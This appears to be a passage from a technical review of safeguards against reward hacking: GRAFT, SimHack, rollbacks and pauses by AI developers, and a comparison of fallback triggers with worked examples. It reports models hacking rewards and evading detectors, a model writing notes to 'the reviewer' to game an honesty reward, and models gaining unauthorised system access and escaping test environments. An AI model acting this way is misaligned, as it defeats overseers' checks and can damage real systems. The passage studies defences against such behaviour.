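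It is less clear why undetected hacks disappear, since the retain set learns from them too. One explanation is that the full model already earns the maximum reward by replacing tests, so it gains little by discovering anything else. This fits the puzzle results, but it would make GRAFT depend on the detector catching the hack that the model finds first. It also can't explain some tests in which smaller models used undetected hacks throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget set may learn a general tendency to hack and take on most of what the model would otherwise have learned from undetected cases, but they have little evidence for this.

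The tests on smaller models used SmolLM2-135M in six toy environments. In one, the model earned 1 for a correct answer and an extra 0.1 for each unnecessary word such as "actually" or "indeed". The detector missed "indeed", and when flagged attempts were penalised, the model learned to use that word consistently. With GRAFT, the full model used unnecessary words but did not learn to favour those that the detector missed. Deleting the forget set reduced hacking more than any other method tested. In these environments, the anchor training included a penalty on flagged attempts, so the retain set was not completely isolated from the detector.

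The largest test used a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the attempts contained hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks had labels. When a prompt told the model trained with GRAFT to cheat, it cheated in none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30 percent for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that prompt, almost all the methods had hacking rates below about 5 percent, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run, and zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent.

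Ward and colleagues chose environments where a penalty was known to fail, and used simple rules as detectors in the reinforcement learning tests. A production system would probably use a language model as its detector, and its blind spots would be less predictable. GRAFT can also reduce performance. If the full model learns to hack on every attempt, it produces no honest solutions to learn from, and some useful skills may end up in the forget set. Without anchor training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six toy environments.

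GRAFT also needs secure training environments, because the full model may hack freely until training ends. Hacking an arithmetic puzzle is harmless, but an agent with access to real computer systems could do damage long before anyone deletes the forget set.

### Predicting when hacking will take over

A developer could also try to choose a training plan that is less likely to produce hacking. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the "onset" of hacking, which it defines as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

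SimHack simulates the model's behaviour without training the model. For each task, it tracks the probabilities of a correct attempt, a hack and any other outcome. At each simulated step, it draws attempts and adjusts these probabilities. A hack on one task can make hacks on other tasks more likely. SimHack estimates the size of these effects from a few real training runs, then simulates a new training plan many times to get a range of points at which hacking might begin.

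In the main test, SimHack learned from ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B and predicted the onset for eight new plans with the larger Qwen3-4B. Its typical prediction was off by 11.3 percent, and its ranking of the plans correlated with the real ranking at 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each plan had an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67. A simulation can be more accurate than real runs because onset varies a lot between runs of the same plan, and five runs are a small sample.

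The researchers then used SimHack to choose four orderings of the training tasks. Hacking became dominant 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orderings, so an onset at step 100 would move to about step 197. The models also solved slightly more tasks honestly before the onset. Starting with easy tasks, a common practice, made the onset earlier. Making more attempts per task could also make it earlier, probably because a rare hack is then easier to find. A hack with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any attempt has a 1.6 percent chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts and a 6.2 percent chance in 64.

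These predictions can help a developer decide when to save a fallback copy or stop training. But half of all attempts are already hacks by the onset, so the developer would want to act well before then. SimHack also needs earlier runs in which a detector could recognise the hacking, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has seen. The experiments used two small models and two loopholes in coding problems.

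### Rollbacks and pauses by developers

Developers of the largest models also intervene by hand. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a rollback in February 2026, during the training of its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that never mentioned one, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before this behaviour appeared. It also changed the training environments so the model would not learn the same habits again.

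By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated each one only after fixing it. The checks still missed some faults, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

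The pause that attracted most attention came in August and had a different stated reason. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three security evaluations, and the UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident on 4 August. Anthropic then paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks, as part of its work on containment and monitoring. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, described this more broadly than Anthropic did, as a pause in the training of unreleased models.

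During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape a training environment, and modified the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Most of the training then resumed, but some environments remained paused until staff could review them by hand or the company had a better classifier. OpenAI also kept many workloads for its Astra models paused until it could move them to stricter security, because it concluded that the models might have critical cyber capabilities.

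Reward hacking may still have contributed to the incidents. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments were partly responsible. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to succeed at its task, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The result supports Anthropic's suspicion but does not show what caused the real incidents.

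In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise in which a model must either give up or go outside the permitted scope.

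## Regret-based and safety-based triggers compared

Regret-based triggers act after unwanted behavior has appeared, like Anthropic's rollback in February 2026, which discarded three days of training after the model had already picked up the habits that led to it. Safety-based triggers act earlier, like Xiaomi's network restrictions, which could stop a model from downloading a published fix before it had copied anything. Which one helps depends on whether the fault shows up in the reward, and on how much the agent can lose before it does.

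### The triggers side by side

The table compares five designs: Safe-FALCON's test for a reward shortfall, Conservative UCB's baseline constraint, Liaw and Plaut's limit on unfamiliar inputs, the predicted-value trigger in Golden Handcuffs, and the Simplex switch to a backup controller.

| | Reward shortfall | Baseline constraint | Unfamiliar input | Predicted value | Backup controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
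| What it observes | Total collected reward | Lower bounds on reward, and a known policy's reward | Distance from familiar inputs, and rewards near them | Future reward expected under the agent's beliefs | Measurements such as speed and distance |
| When it acts | After the loss | Before the action, but it allows losses within a reserve | Before the action if the input is far away, after some losses if it is near | Before the action | Before the action |
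| What it guarantees | A limit on the average loss per round | Total reward above a fixed share of the baseline's | Sublinear regret for any fixed distribution of inputs | The agent is never the first to cause an event with a short description | The backup can always recover the system |
| What it assumes | Contexts and rewards don't drift | A known limit on how bad one action can be | Reward changes gradually, and abstaining is safe | Mentors are safe, and the agent's prior covers every program | The backup and the sensors work as specified |
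| Cost of a false alarm | All later learning | A delay in exploring | The reward from acting, for as long as the block lasts | A mentor's time | Some performance while the backup acts |
| Whether control returns | Never | Once the reserve is large enough | At the next familiar input, but never in a closed cell | Once predicted value is back above −1 | Once the main controller's commands are safe again |

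A trigger can act early and still depend on the reward, as the baseline constraint and Golden Handcuffs both do.

### A model that predicts too much

Suppose an agent's model predicts a reward of 0.9 for an action that actually yields 0.3 on average, while a known baseline yields 0.5. The reward signal is accurate and always lies between 0 and 1. Each round the agent takes this action, it loses an average of 0.2 compared with the baseline.

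A simple reward test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded draws is likely to differ from the true average. With a 5 percent chance of error, the margin after n rounds is √(ln 20/(2n)), and the test fires when the observed average is more than this margin below 0.5. If the observed average is 0.3, the test fires once the margin falls below 0.2, which takes 38 rounds. The expected loss of reward over those rounds is 38 × 0.2 = 7.6.

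This figure is optimistic because, about half the time, the average after 38 rounds will be slightly too high for the test to fire. By the same inequality, a 95 percent chance of catching the fault in one test requires 150 rounds, with a loss of 30.

The designer also can't know that round 38 is the right time to check, because that depends on the action's true reward. The designer could check after every round, but each check is another chance for a run of bad luck to set off the test. If the margin stays as wide as it was for a single test, an action whose rewards vary but have the same true average as the baseline's is certain to set off the test eventually, and one with a very slightly higher average probably will too. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, the designer has to divide that 5 percent among the checks, so each check needs a wider margin.

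| Checks | Rounds until the test fires | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the right time | 38 | 7.6 |
| After 1, 2, 4, 8 … rounds | 128 | 25.6 |
| After every round | 166 | 33.2 |
| After every round, each with an error chance of one in a trillion | 346 | 69.2 |

These figures are again for an observed average of 0.3. In the second and third rows, the kth check gets 1/(k(k+1)) of the 5 percent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues space their checks in the same doubling pattern within each epoch. The last row follows Liaw and Plaut, who allow each confidence bound an error of 1/T⁴ so that the total over a run of T rounds is at most 1/T. Here T is 1,000. Deb and colleagues don't need to divide up the error, because their confidence region holds in every round at once.

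Testing against the model's prediction would be faster. A single test needs only five rounds, with a total loss of 1, to show that an action averaging 0.3 does not average the predicted 0.9. But the same test would eventually reject an action that averages 0.7, even though that is better than the baseline. A designer should therefore compare rewards with the baseline when deciding whether to fall back, and with the prediction only when checking whether the model is wrong.

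With a 10 percent allowance, Conservative UCB plays up to nine baseline rounds for each round on the doubtful action, so the same 38 trials could be spread over about 380 rounds. The total loss is still about 7.6, but the running loss never exceeds 10 percent of what the baseline would have earned by then.

A trigger that blocks every new action would lose nothing here, where the model is wrong. If the model were right, the trigger would lose 0.4 per round, or 400 over 1,000 rounds. A trial loses only 7.6 when the model is wrong, so it is worthwhile if the model has more than about a 2 percent chance of being right.

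### An exploit that the reward overrates

In the three-option bandit, the exploit has an observed reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 0.1. Choosing it loses 0.4 of true reward per round compared with the baseline, or 400 over 1,000 rounds.

The reward test does not trigger because the agent collects exactly the reward its model predicts, and the baseline constraint does not trigger because the observed total is far above the floor. By the two-world argument, no rule that uses only these rewards could trigger here without also blocking a real improvement that yields a reward of 0.9.

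Some regret-based triggers can even make the exploit permanent. Suppose a learner finds the exploit in one epoch and then, because its reward model is also wrong, moves to the honest improvement. Observed reward falls from 0.9 to 0.7. If Safe-FALCON's test detects the drop, the algorithm reverts permanently to the rule with the best record, which is the exploit. Regret balancing has a similar problem when one learner plays the exploit and another plays the honest improvement. Once the first learner's rewards show that 0.9 is achievable, the second learner's claim of low regret looks false, and the algorithm drops it.

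A novelty trigger ignores the reward, so it may fire on an exploit even when the exploit earns a high reward. But, as with Golden Handcuffs, a real improvement may be just as new as the exploit. Blocking both avoids the exploit's loss of 0.4 per round but also gives up the improvement's gain of 0.2. The trigger can block only the exploit if its distance measure happens to place the exploit further from familiar behaviour than the improvement.

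A reward test works again if the designer can occasionally measure the true reward. The gap between 0.5 and 0.1 is large, so a single Hoeffding test needs only 10 measurements. If people audit a random one in 20 rounds, they collect these in about 200 rounds, and the exploit loses about 80 units of reward instead of 400. The arithmetic is the same as for the model that predicted too much, except that the evidence now comes from audits.

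### An action that loses 1,000 at once

Suppose an action loses 1,000 the first time the agent tries it. A reward test would detect this after one round, but the baseline would need 2,000 rounds to earn that much. No improvement in the test can prevent the loss, because the test has no evidence of the harm until it occurs.

The effect of a baseline constraint depends on the reward bounds the designer specifies. Conservative UCB normally assumes that no reward is below zero, so it could allow the action after nine baseline rounds. If the designer specifies that the action's reward may be as low as −1,000, the algorithm first builds up a reserve over 20,009 baseline rounds. It may then take the action and incur the loss, because the constraint applies only to total reward, which the reserve keeps high enough.

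If its assumptions held, Liaw and Plaut's agent would abstain on any input where it could lose 1,000. When the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a loss that large is possible only at inputs more than 1,000 units from familiar ones, and for a run of 1,000 rounds the trusted region ends at about 7 units. But if the reward could change by 200 per unit, the same loss might occur just over 5 units away, inside the trusted region.

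A Golden Handcuffs agent would leave the first use of the action to a mentor if the action's description were short enough for the chosen L. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety result holds even if real rewards can be negative. A Simplex switch would also block the action if engineers had recognised the danger beforehand.

Rare disasters are harder to detect than ones that happen every time. Suppose an action yields a reward of 0.9 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 otherwise. Its average reward is about −0.1, well below the baseline, yet there is a 96 percent chance that the first 38 uses all yield 0.9. Hoeffding's margin grows with the range of possible rewards, so the single test would need about 4.2 million rounds, by which time the action's total reward would be about 2.5 million below the baseline's. A test designed for rare events would be much faster, but it still could not detect the problem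 until at least one disaster had occurred.

Reward tests suit harm that accumulates in small amounts. For rewards between 0 and 1, a single test needs about 1.5/g² rounds to detect a shortfall of g per round, so the loss before detection is about 1.5/g. That is 7.5 for a shortfall of 0.2 and 75 for a shortfall of 0.02. Smaller shortfalls cause a larger total loss because they take much longer to detect, but the agent never loses much in any one round.

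Whether a trial is worthwhile also depends on the size of the possible loss. A model that predicts 0.9 needed only a 2 percent chance of being right to justify a trial when a failed trial lost 7.6. If a failed trial loses 1,000 and a success still gains 400 over 1,000 rounds, that chance must exceed 71 percent. If a failed trial would kill someone, the designer may reject it however small the chance of failure.

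### Evidence from experiments

A search turned up no experiment that tested a reward-shortfall trigger and a safety-based trigger on the same task, so the comparison relies on theory and separate experiments. Liaw and Plaut's simulations with Lipschitz UCB1 come closest, but that algorithm has no rule for detecting a fault in its model.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes CALF-Wrapper, which switches between a learned policy and a fallback controller that reliably reaches a goal and stays there. It decides at each step using the learned policy's critic, a network that estimates future reward. The paper compares CALF-Wrapper with Simplex and with recovery methods like Recovery RL, but not experimentally. A fair test would be hard to set up because those methods are meant to prevent safety violations while CALF-Wrapper is meant to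 reach a goal, so running them on the same problem would mean changing their objectives.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) did, however, compare several safety-based triggers under the same conditions, in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. A novice policy that had mastered easier versions of each task could hand control to an expert at any step and take it back later, but each step of help reduced its score. Some triggers fired when the novice's action probabilities showed low confidence, and others when its input looked different from its training data.

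No method came first in more than three environments. Confidence triggers did significantly better than novelty triggers in 10 of the 19 environments. Surprisingly, handing over at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated triggers in several environments. Danesh and colleagues also trained a handover policy directly on the test tasks, with the expert present. This policy did much better than the practical methods in 10 environments, so there is room for better triggers.

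Random handover is a useful baseline because even a useless trigger looks effective if it fires often enough. In a simulated electricity network, *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) used a learned controller's uncertainty to decide when an optimisation program should take over. With a target of missing 10 percent of critical cases, the program took over in 75.8 percent of episodes and removed 94 percent of the extra constraint cost in critical states. If those states were spread evenly across episodes, choosing the same number of episodes at random would have removed about 76 percent, so the trigger itself would account for about 18 percentage points.

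False alarms also matter more when real faults are rare. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested a monitor that fires when a robot has almost stopped moving and has already taken longer than a successful attempt usually does. In 400 trials it missed none of the 208 failures, but it also fired in 18 percent of the successes, ranging from 3 to 37 percent by task. Most of its alarms were real because more than half of the trials failed. If only 1 percent of trials failed and the other rates stayed the same, about 95 percent of alarms would be false.

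Another risk is that an agent that learns when to fall back will learn to do so every time. In a maze task in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), the agent could try for the goal or take an easy, safe exit with a reward of 0.4. Within a few training steps, it took the exit every time and stopped solving the maze. The same happened at every exit reward of 0.3 or more. The agent learned something useful only when the exit reward was below its success rate at the time. This suggests that a fallback reward suited to a skilled agent can prevent a beginner from improving.

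Even a good trigger can do harm if the fallback is weak. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a recovery policy took control of a simulated two-legged walker when the walker was about to fall. A recovery policy that prevented the fall in 97 percent of these cases reduced falls during training by a factor of 3.94, but reward also dropped by 25 percent. Under the same trigger, policies that prevented 72 and 58 percent of falls led to about three times as many falls as having no recovery policy, and the walker failed to learn its task. A designer can measure this percentage with little effort before training by starting the recovery policy in states where the walker would otherwise fall.

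### Combining triggers

Since each trigger misses some kinds of fault, a designer can use several. A safety-based trigger can block actions that might do irreversible harm, and a reward test can check for losses among the remaining actions. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm combines the two through its trusted region and its rule for closing cells. Occasional audits of the true reward would also help protect against exploits.

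The designer also has to decide whether one alarm is enough to activate the fallback. Suppose two triggers each miss 20 percent of faults and raise false alarms in 5 percent of fault-free cases, and their errors are independent. If either trigger can activate the fallback, the pair misses 4 percent of faults and raises false alarms in almost 10 percent of fault-free cases. If both have to fire, the pair misses 36 percent of faults but raises false alarms in only 0.25 percent of fault-free cases. Acting on one alarm makes sense for a brief handover that might prevent a crash, while requiring both is more reasonable for a permanent switch like Safe-FALCON's.

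These gains disappear when both triggers rely on the same faulty signal. If they miss exactly the same faults, the pair still misses 20 percent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' second test, which looks at reward within the current epoch, improves on a test of total reward when the reward is sound. Suppose a learner averages 0.7 for 1,000 rounds and then drops to 0.3. A test that compares total reward with 0.5 per round will not fire for another 1,000 rounds, because the earlier surplus offsets the fall, and over those rounds the learner earns 200 less than the baseline. A test on recent rounds could fire after about 38. The second test adds nothing against the exploit, because the recent average is also 0.9.

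CALF-Wrapper takes its critic from the same training checkpoint as the policy it checks, so an error in the training reward can lead the policy to choose a bad action and the critic to rate it highly. Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper by adding noise to the critic's estimates, but a faulty reward is a harder test than random noise because it shifts the estimates consistently in one direction. The wrapper's guarantee of reaching the goal comes from the fallback controller, so the guarantee offers more protection against a bad reward if the designer defines the goal separately from that reward.

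One trigger can also hide evidence that another needs. Suppose a safety-based trigger puts the baseline in control for half of all rounds, and the learner's actions average a reward of 0.3. The overall average is 0.4, and a single reward test needs 150 rounds to show that this is below the baseline's 0.5. A test that counted only the learner's rounds would need 38 of them, or about 76 rounds in total. In the *SafeExplorer* experiment, the trained walker earned about 636 with its recovery policy available and only about 260 without it, so the combined figure was a poor measure of what the walker had learned. The system should therefore record which policy chose each action, and the reward test should count only the learner's choices.
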